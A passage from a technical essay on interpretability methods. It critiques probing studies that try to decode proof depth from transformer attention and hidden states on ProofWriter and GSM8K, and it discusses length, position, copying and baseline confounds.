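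The simplest remedy is to leave out depth 0, as the invented dataset does. Rewording the facts helps less. Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers paraphrase theories, and one paraphrase says in a single sentence that Alan is round, red, kind and green and "tends to be rather blue". The query "Alan is kind" still has depth 0 but no longer copies a sentence. Models trained only on the original template sentences scored 100% on depth-0 questions in that style, but between 75.5% and 86.2% on the paraphrased ones. Exact wording clearly helped those models, but a probe could still use the fact that "Alan" and "kind" appear in the same sentence, even in the paraphrase.

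Words also differ in how often they occur in facts and in the conclusions of rules. The ProofWriter theory about Dave, Erin, Fiona and Gary shows how much this can reveal:

| Word | Rules that conclude it | Facts that state it | Average depth of provable queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| nice | 1 | 0 | 2.75 |
| young | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| red | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| green | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| smart | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
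| cold | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| kind | 0 | 3 | 0 |

No rule concludes that anyone is kind, so a query about kindness either repeats a fact or has no proof. Nobody is nice in the starting facts, so proving that someone is nice always takes at least one rule. A probe could rank many of the queries in this theory by counting how often each word occurs in the facts.

Counting the facts about each person still predicts depth when we compare only queries with the same last word. "Erin is nice", "Dave is nice", "Gary is nice" and "Fiona is nice" have depths 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the theory states five facts about Erin, four about Dave, three about Gary and two about Fiona, so the count ranks the queries perfectly. Other theories won't fit this pattern as neatly, but the tendency for more facts to go with shallower proofs should be common, because adding a fact to a theory without negation can make a proof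 shallower but never deeper.

RuleTaker's questions reduce one of these cues. Clark and colleagues drew half of the statements with no proof from the conclusions of rules whose conditions don't hold, so a query that appears in a conclusion isn't necessarily true. Their models still had trouble with such statements. On one hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits, a model trained on questions up to depth 1 scored 97.5%, while the model trained on all depths scored 76.7%. Almost all the errors at higher training depths involved a query that matched the conclusion of a rule whose conditions failed. Clark and colleagues attribute these errors to the training data, where similar examples were very rare. The models may have learned to treat some rule conclusions as true without checking the conditions.

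A depth probe should therefore have to beat a baseline given both these counts and the theory's length. Counterfactual pairs, which change one sentence and keep the query the same, avoid differences in names and words.

### The position of the query

Queries about one theory all start at the same token position, so the within-theory comparison holds query position constant. Experiments that compare different theories need another way to control it.

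Putting the query first also fixes its position. But with causal attention, where tokens attend only to earlier ones, the query's hidden states then contain no information about the theory. The researcher has to probe a later token, such as the last one in the theory, and that token's position again depends on the theory's length.

Padding every theory to the same length keeps the query at the end but adds irrelevant text. If the padding consists of distractor rules, the number of distractors becomes a clue to depth. Padding that the model can't attend to avoids this, but it may not hide the length. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over $T$ visible tokens gives the first one a weight of $1/T$, so later layers can still recover $T$.

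Researchers can also vary the query's position independently of depth, but adding a random amount of filler isn't enough. Suppose we add between 0 and 9 filler sentences, each as long as a rule, to the theories in the original invented dataset. The correlation between query position and depth falls only from 0.71 to 0.34, because the original length still affects the position. To remove the correlation, we have to choose the final position first and then add enough filler to reach it. If we choose from four equally likely positions, the amount of filler has a correlation of −0.58 with depth, so the filler also needs a control.

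Shuffling the premises stops a rule's position from revealing its place in the proof, but it doesn't change the position of the query. Some RuleTaker theories already mix facts and rules, while the theory about Fiona lists all the facts first.

Shuffling the premises can also change the computation the model has to do. If "Bob is big" comes before "Big people are rough", the rule's tokens can attend to the fact, and the activations at those tokens may already encode the conclusion that Bob is rough. If the rule comes first, the activations at its tokens contain nothing about Bob, so the two have to be combined at a later token. When a long chain is in reverse order, much more of the computation may happen at the last few tokens.

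Premise order affects model behavior. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that premise order had a significant effect even on problems that need only "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the witness statements raised GPT-4o's score by 8.14 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16.48. The score was a correlation between the models' answers and the correct ones.

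Depth doesn't depend on sentence order, so a probe that decodes depth should ideally make the same prediction for every order. If the prediction changes, we should check whether the model still answers the query correctly, because the probe may have relied on position or the model may have been unable to do the deduction in that order.

### Training on some lengths and testing on others

Researchers sometimes check whether a probe relies on length by training it on short inputs and testing it on longer ones, but a probe that relies on length may still pass. Suppose we train a regression probe on the theories with up to four rules in the original invented dataset. If it uses only $n$, it learns that average depth is $0.5 + 0.5n$. The same formula holds for theories with five to seven rules, so its predictions there still have a correlation of 0.5 with depth.

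The test has to change the relation between length and depth. We could keep depths 1 to 4 but use four to seven distractors instead of zero to three. The rule-count probe would then overestimate depth by 2 on average, while a probe that reads depth would be unaffected. The correlation between the rule-count probe's predictions and depth would still be 0.71, so it would not reveal this error. A stronger test reverses the relation by using six distractors at depth 1, four at depth 2, two at depth 3 and none at depth 4, which gives theories of seven, six, five and four rules. The rule-count probe's predictions then have a rank correlation of −1 with depth, compared with 1 for a probe that reads depth.

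Running the surface baseline on the same split shows whether a test is hard enough. Garg did this for probes that predict whether a statement is true. On two datasets that compare numbers, a classifier using only short sequences of letters and words scored 97% to 99%, so high probe scores there meant little. Trained on those datasets and tested on Spanish–English translations, the same classifier scored 49%, while the published probes still reached 97%. The translation test ruled out wording as an explanation for the probes' scores, which more number comparisons could not have done.

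For the same reason, researchers should recompute the floor for every test set. In the invented dataset, the best guess from $n$ is right 25% of the time for theories with four rules, 50% for those with six and 100% for those with seven. A probe's raw score could therefore be higher for longer theories even if it decoded depth no better.

A probe can fail on longer theories even if it doesn't rely on length. The model may fail to complete longer deductions, or it may encode depth along a different direction when the input is long. To separate these cases, a researcher can check whether the model still answers correctly and then train a new probe on the longer theories. If the new probe beats the floor for those theories, depth is still decodable, but in a form the original probe didn't learn.

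## Proof-tree height in LLaMA's attention, compared with an untrained model

Hou and colleagues made an early attempt to recover proof trees from inside a language model, to find out whether models answer reasoning problems by recalling memorised answers or by working through the steps. Their method, MechanisticProbe, uses a model's attention weights to predict which sentences of a theory belong to a proof and the position of each in that proof. They compared the results with those from the same probe on a model with random weights.

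Attention weights are indirect evidence on this question. The model computes them from its hidden states, and information about the facts and rules can reach the query's tokens only through attention, directly or by way of other tokens. But a large weight doesn't prove that the model used what it attended to.

### From attention weights to a tree

The nodes of the proof tree are the input sentences. For the query "Bob is rough", the fact "Bob is big" has height 0 and the rule "Anyone big is rough" has height 1. Hou and colleagues used only ProofWriter queries of depth 0 and 1 with a single annotated proof.

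For an input of 100 tokens, LLaMA has millions of attention weights. To reduce them, Hou and colleagues kept only the attention from the question's tokens to the theory. They averaged it over the tokens of each statement, took the maximum over the question's tokens, and averaged over attention heads, which are the parallel units that compute attention in each layer:

$$a_\ell(S) = \operatorname*{mean}_{h}\ \max_{q \in Q}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in S}\ A_{\ell,h}(q,t)$$

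Here $A_{\ell,h}(q,t)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $t$ of statement $S$ when it updates token $q$ of the question $Q$. Hou and colleagues reduced each statement to one number per layer. They also dropped layers whose attention could be removed with little effect on the model's accuracy. In the main setting, this removed 13 of LLaMA's 32 layers and left 19 numbers per statement.

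The probe is a nearest-neighbour classifier. It labels a statement by a vote among the eight most similar statements in its training data, with closer ones counting for more. It has no weights to train, so it is very unlikely to learn deduction itself. One classifier predicts whether a statement is useful, meaning that it belongs to the proof, and another predicts the height of the useful ones. Hou and colleagues turn each average F1 into a probing score:

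$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

$F_{\text{random}}$ comes from the untrained model. The formula is the same as Garg's, which measures a share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling, and here the untrained model is the floor. Hou and colleagues call this baseline a control task, but it randomises the weights rather than the labels.

### GPT-2 and the k-th smallest number

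Hou and colleagues first tested the method on a task without sentences. GPT-2 receives a list of 16 numbers and must output the $k$-th smallest. They trained a separate copy for each $k$ from 1 to 8, and accuracy ranged from 99.6% down to 91.3%. The useful numbers are the $k$ smallest, and the height label marks which of them is the $k$-th smallest.

The trained copies scored between 77 and 94 out of 100 on usefulness and between 88 and 98 on height. GPT-2 without this extra training never gave the right answer, and scored 6 to 26 on usefulness and at most 21 on height. For $k=7$, this GPT-2's raw height F1 was 51.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 51.8%, so its probing score was −1.3, even though Hou and colleagues give the range of scores as 0 to 1.

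Length and position can't explain these results, because every list has 16 numbers in random order. The usefulness score was high in the early layers, while the height score stayed low until layer 10 of 12. This fits a model that first finds the small numbers and then selects one. But the model has to output the $k$-th smallest number at the last token, and attending to that number is the obvious way to copy it, so the height score may mostly reflect copying the answer.

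On lists of 64 numbers, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15% as $k$ rose to 32. The height score dropped to zero at around $k=20$, while usefulness stayed above 30. The copies could still locate many of the small numbers even when they could no longer pick out the right one.

To test whether GPT-2 uses these attention patterns, Hou and colleagues removed attention heads. They measured how narrowly each head focuses with an entropy:

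$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log p_i$$

$p_i$ is the head's average attention to the $i$-th smallest number for size entropy, and to the $i$-th number in the list for position entropy. An entropy of 0 means the head always attends to the same rank or position, and 1 means it spreads its attention evenly.

Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy had little effect. For $k=1$, even 90% could be removed by position entropy with little effect. Hou and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 reasons by following the tree. The experiment shows that GPT-2 needs heads that respond to rank, but almost any way of finding the $k$-th smallest number would need them. A test of the two-step account would remove the heads that find the candidates separately from those that select the answer, and check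 whether each removal causes the expected kind of mistake.

They didn't repeat the pruning experiment on ProofWriter, so the causal evidence covers only ranking numbers, not applying rules. In a later paper, *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue aim to locate the attention heads responsible for individual reasoning steps.

### LLaMA on ProofWriter

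Hou and colleagues used two versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ProofWriter. The few-shot version's prompt included four solved examples before each problem. The fine-tuned version had further training on ProofWriter and answered every question correctly. Hou and colleagues grouped the depth-1 problems by number of statements, which holds premise count constant within each group.

| Statements | Few-shot accuracy | Usefulness, few-shot | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, few-shot | Height, fine-tuned |
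|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 94.8% | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 95.1% | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5% | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6% | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4% | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1% | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The two-statement case has no usefulness score because the proof needs both statements. With 24 statements, the few-shot model scores only 9.4 on usefulness but 80.3 on height. The probe barely distinguishes the statements that belong to the proof from the rest, but when given only those that belong, it can usually put them in order.

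The usefulness result is weaker than it may look. With 24 statements, the raw F1 is 53.3%. A classifier that labeled every statement useless would score about 48% if the proof needed two of the 24. At depth 0 the few-shot model scores 57.2, but the useful statement there usually repeats the query, so attention to matching words could be enough to produce that score.

A model may use the proof and still get a low usefulness score. The fine-tuned model always answers correctly but scores only 17.3 with 24 statements. One possible reason is that the probe reads only attention from the question. In the released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), the prompt lists all facts before all rules, so the question's tokens may get the conclusion from a rule's tokens without attending much to the fact. Averaging over heads could also hide a single head that attends to the right statements.

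Hou and colleagues also probed LLaMA on about 1,000 science questions with annotated reasoning trees from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). At depth 1, the height score was 61.7. The usefulness score was 97.5, even though the model answered only 56% of the questions correctly.

### Height 0 is a fact and height 1 is a rule

The high height scores on ProofWriter have a much simpler explanation than deduction. A depth-1 proof applies one rule to one or more facts, so every useful sentence is either a fact, at height 0, or a rule, at height 1. The classifier can therefore get a perfect score by distinguishing facts like "Erin is cold" from rules like "If someone is cold then they are rough".

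This distinction requires no knowledge of the proof. The two kinds of sentence differ in words and length, and in the released code also in position, because the rules come last. Any of these differences could affect attention. For example, a rule contains words such as "if" and "then", which may receive little attention from the question and lower the sentence's average attention.

A program that checked only whether a sentence is a rule would therefore score 100% on the height task as the paper defines it. The few-shot probe's raw score with 24 statements is lower, at 90.5%. If we use the program's score as the baseline, no probe can exceed it, so the task can't provide evidence of deduction.

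There is one small exception in the released code. When a proof uses two facts, the code keeps only the first link in the tree and gives the second fact the same height as the rule. The program would get those second facts wrong, but because the labels themselves are wrong, this doesn't make the task a better test of reasoning.

The layer-by-layer results on ProofWriter have the same problem. The probe's score for usefulness stops rising at about layer 2, while its score for height keeps rising until the middle layers. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that LLaMA first selects the useful statements and then works out the reasoning step. It could also mean that attention to facts and attention to rules become easier to tell apart as the probe receives more layers.

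A theory of 24 statements has about 22 distractors, including both facts and rules. As a simple check, we could train the height probe on the useful statements and apply it to the distractors. If it separates distractor facts from distractor rules just as well, it has learned sentence type rather than position in the proof.

Proofs of depth 2 would remove part of the confound, because they contain two rules at different heights. In the proof that Erin is white, "If someone is cold then they are rough" has height 1 and "If someone is rough then they are white" has height 2. The two rules have the same sentence form, but word overlap still distinguishes them, because only the second shares the word "white" with the query. A fair test would also need distractor rules that end in "white".

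### An untrained model with a perfect score

The raw height scores in the appendix reveal a second problem:

| Statements | Untrained | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 98.4 |
| 12 | 49.8 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| 16 | 44.4 | 87.7 | 94.1 |
| 20 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| 24 | 51.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |

With two statements, the untrained model also scores 100%. The formula then gives

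$$S = \frac{1 - 1}{1 - 1} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined, but the paper's main results list a probing score of 100 for both trained versions. Hou and colleagues don't comment on this, and the discrepancy appears only when we compare the two sets of results. Either the raw score for the untrained model is a mistake or the probing score of 100 is. If the raw score is right, the two-statement problems provide no evidence that training made any difference.

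An untrained model could plausibly get a perfect score here because the one fact always comes first and the one rule second. Random weights spread attention almost evenly, so each token receives close to one divided by the number of tokens sharing the attention. Theories with two statements have similar lengths, so small differences between the fact and the rule may still be detectable. In larger theories, variation in total length could hide them.

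With four or more statements, the untrained model scores between 44% and 55%, about what guessing between two equally common heights would give. As a baseline, it therefore controls for little more than shuffled labels would. Subtracting its score corrects for guessing, but not for any accuracy gained by telling facts from rules.

The comparison is also uneven, because the released code gives the few-shot model four solved examples and the untrained model none. The code averages over the question's tokens for the untrained model but takes the maximum for the few-shot model. It also uses all 32 layers of the untrained model but only 19 of the few-shot model. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the weights, although these differences may matter little.

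### Height and accuracy

Hou and colleagues argue that the height score matters because it correlates with accuracy. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems each and calculated accuracy and the probing scores for height and usefulness on each sample. Across samples, the few-shot model's accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the usefulness score.

Theory size could produce some of this correlation. The samples in the released code mix theories of all sizes, and both accuracy and the height score are lower for large theories than for small ones. A sample with more small theories should therefore score higher on both. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because usefulness falls even more steeply with theory size but correlates less strongly with accuracy. Calculating the correlation separately for each number of statements would show how much size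 contributes.

The code also draws one set of solved examples to measure accuracy and another to record attention, so the choice of examples for a particular prompt can't explain the correlation. It has to come from the problems themselves, and a problem can be easy for both the model and the probe without the model building a proof tree.

A further experiment added "That ... is false" to a statement the proof didn't need. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4 when it was high. But the code for finding an unneeded statement searches for the sentence's text in a proof that contains only labels such as "triple1", so it never finds a match and always negates the first sentence of the theory. If the published results came from this version, some of the lost accuracy may come from problems where the proof needed that sentence.

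### What random weights rule out

A random-weights baseline shows when the text and the architecture alone could explain a probe's score. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on recurrent networks. With all the labelled data, probes on an untrained network came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained one at part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 at a more detailed grammatical task. Untrained networks preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained one, so the probes could memorise word combinations and their tags. With only 1% of the labelled data, probes on the untrained network scored below a rule that gives each word its most common tag.

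*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* gives a more extreme example from models of brain recordings. On one task, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.836 with a trained model and 0.835 with one whose weights were random. Without the random model for comparison, we might have attributed the whole result to training.

Some researchers replace the hidden states with random vectors, as in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026). This removes the input as well as the training, so the probe can learn only how common each label is. An untrained model with random weights is a stricter baseline when it passes on useful information about the text. The untrained LLaMA did so when the probe classified statements as useful or useless. With eight statements it scored 63%, while labelling every statement useless would score at most about 43%.

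But neither baseline controls for surface quantities that training makes easier to decode. A language model learns that "if" introduces a condition and that a sentence such as "Erin is cold" doesn't contain one. Its attention may then differ between facts and rules even if the model never applies a rule to a fact. The height scores fit this explanation well, because the untrained model scores near chance and the trained model scores far above it.

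*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with random networks but calls it "a low bar". It also suggests other comparisons, such as resetting only some blocks of a network or probing it partway through training. A more direct check for surface cues is to train the same kind of classifier on the text alone, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does with short character sequences. On ProofWriter's depth-1 proofs, such a classifier should score nearly 100% on height just by recognising the wording of rules.

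LLaMA itself could provide another useful baseline. It answered 49.6% of the depth-1 questions correctly with no solved examples and 53.0% with eight, both close to chance. With four examples it did much better, although its weights and knowledge of English were the same. If the height probe scored about as well when LLaMA was close to guessing, the score would have little to do with whatever produced the correct answers.

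## Node depth in Qwen3 hidden states on ProofWriter

In Hou and colleagues' study, facts and rules had different heights, so a probe could predict the label from the sentence's form. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models by labeling only statements such as "Fiona is cold" and "Fiona is green". Rules appear in their proof graphs as arrows instead of nodes. They also decode depth directly from the hidden states instead of from attention weights. The study, first published in January 2026 and later revised, is the most direct attempt so far to decode proof depth from a transformer.

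### Structural probes for syntax

The method comes from research on grammar. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether ELMo and BERT encode a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is next to "was" in the sentence.

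The probe is a matrix $B$, trained so that distances and lengths match the tree:

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{links between words } i \text{ and } j, \qquad \|Bh_i\|^2 \approx \text{depth of word } i$$

The squared length of each word's vector can exactly equal the word's depth while the squared distance between any two vectors exactly equals the number of links between their words. Suppose every link has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the directions of the links between the word and the root. The squared length of the vector is then the word's depth. Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels the directions they share, and the squared length of what remains is the number of links between the two words. In practice, Hewitt and Manning found that $B$ needed no more than 64 or 128 output dimensions.

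A word on its own reveals a lot about its place in a tree, since a main verb is often the root and an article almost never is. The probe therefore has to beat more than chance:

| Input to the depth probe | Correlation with true depth | Root identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word position only | 0.27 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 0.56 | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 0.75 | 64.4% |
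| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.87 | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 0.89 | 90.1% |

Random mixing of the word vectors was enough for a correlation of 0.75, and training ELMo added only 0.12 to that.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* later tested structural probes on nonsense sentences with normal grammar. The share of links that one type of probe placed correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and in one case BERT's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%. The probes had apparently relied on meaning as well as syntax. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* distinguishes between what a probe can show, that a model encodes a property in a form the probe can extract, and the stronger claim that the model has learned the property.

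### One statement at a time

Zhong and colleagues replace the parse tree with a proof graph. A statement's node depth is the length of the longest path back to it from the conclusion. In the proof that Fiona is nice, the six statements (that she is cold, green, young, smart, red and nice) have node depths from 0 to 5.

For each statement $v$, they give the model the whole theory followed by that one statement. They then average the hidden states of the statement's tokens at a chosen layer:

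$$z_v = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{span}(v)|} \sum_{t \in \mathrm{span}(v)} h_t$$

The input to Qwen3 is 14 facts, nine rules and the statement "Fiona is smart", with no question to answer. It doesn't include the rest of the proof, so the probe can't learn the order of the steps from a written solution. It also doesn't include the query, unless the statement happens to be the query.

This does not match the labels. In the enlarged theory that also states "Fiona is red", that sentence has node depth 1 when the query is "Fiona is nice" but 0 when it is the query. The input is the same in both cases, so no probe could get both right. A hidden state could instead encode the round in which forward chaining derives the statement, which usually equals the node depth.

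Qwen3's tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the vectors for "Fiona" and "is" are identical in all six inputs. The six averages can differ only because of the last word and any punctuation after it.

The depth probe is a single direction $w$ that predicts depth as $\hat{d}(v) = w^\top z_v$. Training minimizes the ranking loss described earlier, $\log(1 + e^{-(\hat{d}(u) - \hat{d}(v))})$, where $u$ is one step deeper than $v$ in the same proof. The loss is 0.13 if the probe scores the deeper statement 2 points higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 2.13 if it scores the deeper one 2 points lower.

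Two more probes predict how many steps separate a pair of statements and whether one directly supports the other:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{dist}}(u,v) = a^\top |z_u - z_v|, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{adj}}(u,v) = \sigma\big(b^\top |z_u - z_v|\big)$$

The bars take the absolute value of each coordinate separately, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The distance probe trains only on pairs where one statement leads to the other, because other pairs have no defined distance. Zhong and colleagues build on Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, but unlike that probe, their formula doesn't define a distance in a transformed space and can give negative values.

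The procedure builds a graph from the three predictions. The statement with the greatest predicted depth becomes the final conclusion, and every arrow points from a shallower statement to a deeper one. Each statement except the conclusion gets its most probable outgoing arrow. The procedure then adds any other arrow whose predicted distance is below one threshold and whose predicted probability is above another, with both thresholds tuned on separate data.

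### The peak near layer 25

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the probes for depth, distance and adjacency all improve quickly in the early layers, do best around layer 25 and decline slightly towards the end. Zhong and colleagues score the depth and distance probes by Spearman correlation within each proof, and the adjacency probe by F1.

In one proof with six true links, the order predicted at layer 0 mixes up the premise, the intermediate conclusions and the final conclusion. By layer 8, the reconstruction includes four of the true links but also many false ones, because the depth probe gives the statements similar scores. At layer 22, it includes five of the six, the order is nearly perfect and few false links remain. By layer 28, it no longer includes the longest link, and some of the false links have returned.

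The same rise and decline occur in models from other families, including Llama-3.2-3B and the 32-billion-parameter K2-Think. Scores depend more on model size than on training method, and larger models score higher. Larger models usually also have longer hidden states, so their probes have more weights to fit. Probing untrained copies of each size would show how much of the improvement comes from these extra weights.

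Zhong and colleagues also trained the depth probe with other losses. Regression and ranking gave similar results, although ranking was more stable in the last layers. Classification was more variable and worse at identifying the final conclusion. They suggest this is because classification ignores the order of the depths, but the scoring may also contribute. A classifier predicts a whole-number depth, so several statements can tie for deepest. Using the expected depth, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, instead would nearly always avoid ties and make the comparison fairer.

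### Do deeper statements need later layers?

The probe also seems to predict the depth of shallow statements best from earlier layers and that of deep statements best from later ones, as we would expect if the model derived one conclusion after another. But this result relies on the average absolute difference between predicted and true depth, which is a poor measure for a probe trained by ranking. The ranking loss rewards the right order and doesn't tie the scores to the numbers 0 to 5.

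A probe with no information about depth could produce the reported pattern. If it gave every statement the same score at each layer, and that score rose from 0 in the early layers to 5 in the late ones, its error would be lowest in the early layers for depth-0 statements and in the late layers for depth-5 statements. Such a drift is plausible, because layers add to the hidden states and their length tends to grow. Unless Zhong and colleagues rescaled the scores for this analysis, the pattern can't show that deeper conclusions take more layers. A better measure would be how often, at each layer, the probe ranks a depth-5 statement above a depth-4 statement from the same proof.

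The adjacency probe has a similar result, with links that span more levels becoming readable in later layers. Raw scores are hard to compare across spans because linked pairs are much more common at some spans than others, so Zhong and colleagues rescale each span's scores to run from 0 at its worst layer to 1 at its best. But this hides the size of the effect, since even scores that barely change between layers are stretched to the same range. The longest span has only 88 linked pairs in the test set, so small fluctuations could determine which layer looks best.

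### Graphs that are mostly chains

The number of pairs at each difference in depth shows what the test proofs look like:

| Difference in depth | Pairs | Directly linked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6,026 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 7.7% |

In a single chain of six statements, five pairs differ in depth by 1, four differ by 2, and so on down to one pair that differs by 5. The counts in the table are close to these proportions, so most of the proofs must be nearly chains of depth 5, with an occasional extra premise or shortcut.

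In a chain, depth determines everything else about the graph. The distance between two statements is the difference in their depths, and two statements are linked if they are one level apart. If we knew only the true depths in the test set and linked every pair one level apart, 90% of our links would be right and we would find 82% of the true ones, for an F1 of 86% over all pairs. A good reconstruction is therefore mostly evidence that the probes order statements by depth, and adds little evidence that the hidden states encode a branching graph.

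A better test of that claim would use the exceptions in the test set, which are 601 pairs that are one level apart but not linked and 1,173 links that skip at least one level. An adjacency probe that correctly identified these cases would be decoding information that depth alone doesn't provide.

### What the baselines leave open

Zhong and colleagues score each proof separately, so theory length, rule count and the statement's starting position can't affect the ranking. The main probe also clearly beats all three baselines.

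One baseline gives the model the statement without the theory. It tests whether the statement's words predict depth, for example because some adjectives occur more often in final conclusions. This baseline predicts depth weakly, so words that predict depth across theories explain only part of the main score.

Another baseline replaces the hidden states with a bag of words and does even worse. Including the theory's words wouldn't help a linear probe, because they would add the same amount to the score of every statement in a proof. This baseline therefore also tests only the statement's own words.

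The scores fall almost to zero when the labels are shuffled. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe's success doesn't come from its own expressive power, but a better reason to think so is that a linear probe can't chain rules.

None of the three can detect that premises repeat sentences of the theory while derived conclusions normally don't. Zhong and colleagues' appendices include no control for this either, so we can only estimate its effect from the design.

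A probe that detected only copies would score 0.65 on a chain of six statements, as calculated earlier, and one more cue can raise this. The word "nice" appears in no fact in the Fiona theory. A program could rank the copied statement first and the statement whose adjective appears in no fact last, leaving the other four tied. It would score 0.85 on this proof and identify the final conclusion correctly without applying a rule. Other theories may not have such a word, but a correlation well above zero doesn't require deduction.

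Detecting copies improves the training loss less than it improves the evaluation score. In a chain of six statements, a copy detector separates only one of the five training pairs, the one with depths 0 and 1. In the evaluation, placing the copy below all five other statements raises the Spearman correlation.

The curves over layers don't rule out copying. Zhong and colleagues see a sign of developing reasoning structure in the main probe improving while the statement-only baseline stays flat. But detecting that a statement repeats an earlier sentence also requires the theory and some layers of attention, so a copying cue would produce an early rise in the main probe and none in the baseline.

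Copying probably explains only part of the result, though. In the example traced across layers, the probe also put the intermediate conclusions in nearly the right order, whereas a copy detector would have left them tied. The peak around layer 25 also seems late for a cue as simple as repetition. Both observations suggest that the hidden states contain information beyond repetition, but neither shows how much of the average score that information accounts for.

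Another of the study's measures, leaf accuracy, depends even more directly on copying. When there are n premises, leaf accuracy is the share of them that the probe places among the n shallowest statements. A perfect copy detector would score 100%.

### Arithmetic problems have the same cue

Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Because GSM8K has no annotated proofs, they asked GPT-5 mini to turn each worked solution into a graph, and they kept those with a depth of at least 5. The scores followed a similar curve across layers to those on ProofWriter and were generally higher.

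Surface cues are probably stronger in GSM8K. In one problem, Ernesto is 11, Jayden will be half his age in three years, and the question is how old Jayden is now. The premises contain numbers from the problem, while the derived statements contain the new numbers 14, 7 and 4. The final conclusion, "Jayden is 4 years old now", also repeats much of the question's wording. A probe could use the new numbers to recognise derived statements and the overlap with the question to recognise the last one.

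The statement-only and bag-of-words baselines were slightly stronger on GSM8K than on ProofWriter. Zhong and colleagues attribute this difference to more informative surface cues. Neither baseline can compare a statement with the problem text, so both may underestimate these cues.

### Two tests for copying

The easiest test would reuse the hidden states that Zhong and colleagues already have. They could train and score the depth probe only on derived conclusions, leaving out the premises.

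The result would still need a text baseline with access to the theory. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses such a baseline in a study of which reasoning steps matter most. The baseline's features include each step's relative position, token length and word overlap with the prompt. Overlap with the whole prompt would be too coarse for ProofWriter, because all the words of "Fiona is green" occur somewhere in the theory. The greatest overlap with any single sentence would work better, since an exact copy of a theory sentence would have the maximum value.

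A stronger test would change the depths while keeping these cues fixed. Adding "Fiona is red" to the Fiona theory moves "Fiona is nice" from round 5 of forward chaining to round 2 but leaves "Fiona is smart" in round 3, so their order reverses.

Neither statement appears verbatim in either theory. The wording of the statements and the number of facts that call someone smart or nice are the same in both. A probe that reads depth should reverse its ranking of the two statements between theories, while a probe that relies on copying or word counts should not. A set of such pairs with different names, adjectives and rules would distinguish depth from the cues that the published baselines miss. The labels should be rounds of forward chaining, because "Fiona is smart" isn't part of the shorter proof that she is nice.

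### Reading the graph during generation

Zhong and colleagues also track the graph while a model writes out its reasoning. They stop the text at various points and either append each proof statement, as before, or read the tokens where the model has mentioned the statement. They call the F1 of the reconstructed links DAG-F1, where DAG stands for "directed acyclic graph", a graph whose arrows never form a loop.

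On ProofWriter, DAG-F1 starts out similar for problems that Qwen3-14B will get right and those it will get wrong. It then rises steadily for the problems the model gets right and stays fairly flat for the rest. In a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering, DAG-F1 rises before accuracy does. The patterns are similar but noisier on GSM8K and on TACO, a set of programming problems.

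DAG-F1 might therefore help detect reasoning that is going wrong, but the text could explain the rise. As the model writes, it states conclusions, usually in the order it derives them. A program could sort the statements by first mention and recover much of the graph without hidden states. Successful solutions probably also state more of the correct proof.

Position was held constant when each statement directly followed the theory, but it becomes a confound once the probe is applied to the model's own text. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), control classifiers that used only position or only text could partly identify the reasoning operation (the kind of step in written reasoning), but probes on hidden states did better in all three models. The same comparison for DAG-F1 would show whether the hidden states contain information beyond the written solution.

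### Steering towards the correct proof

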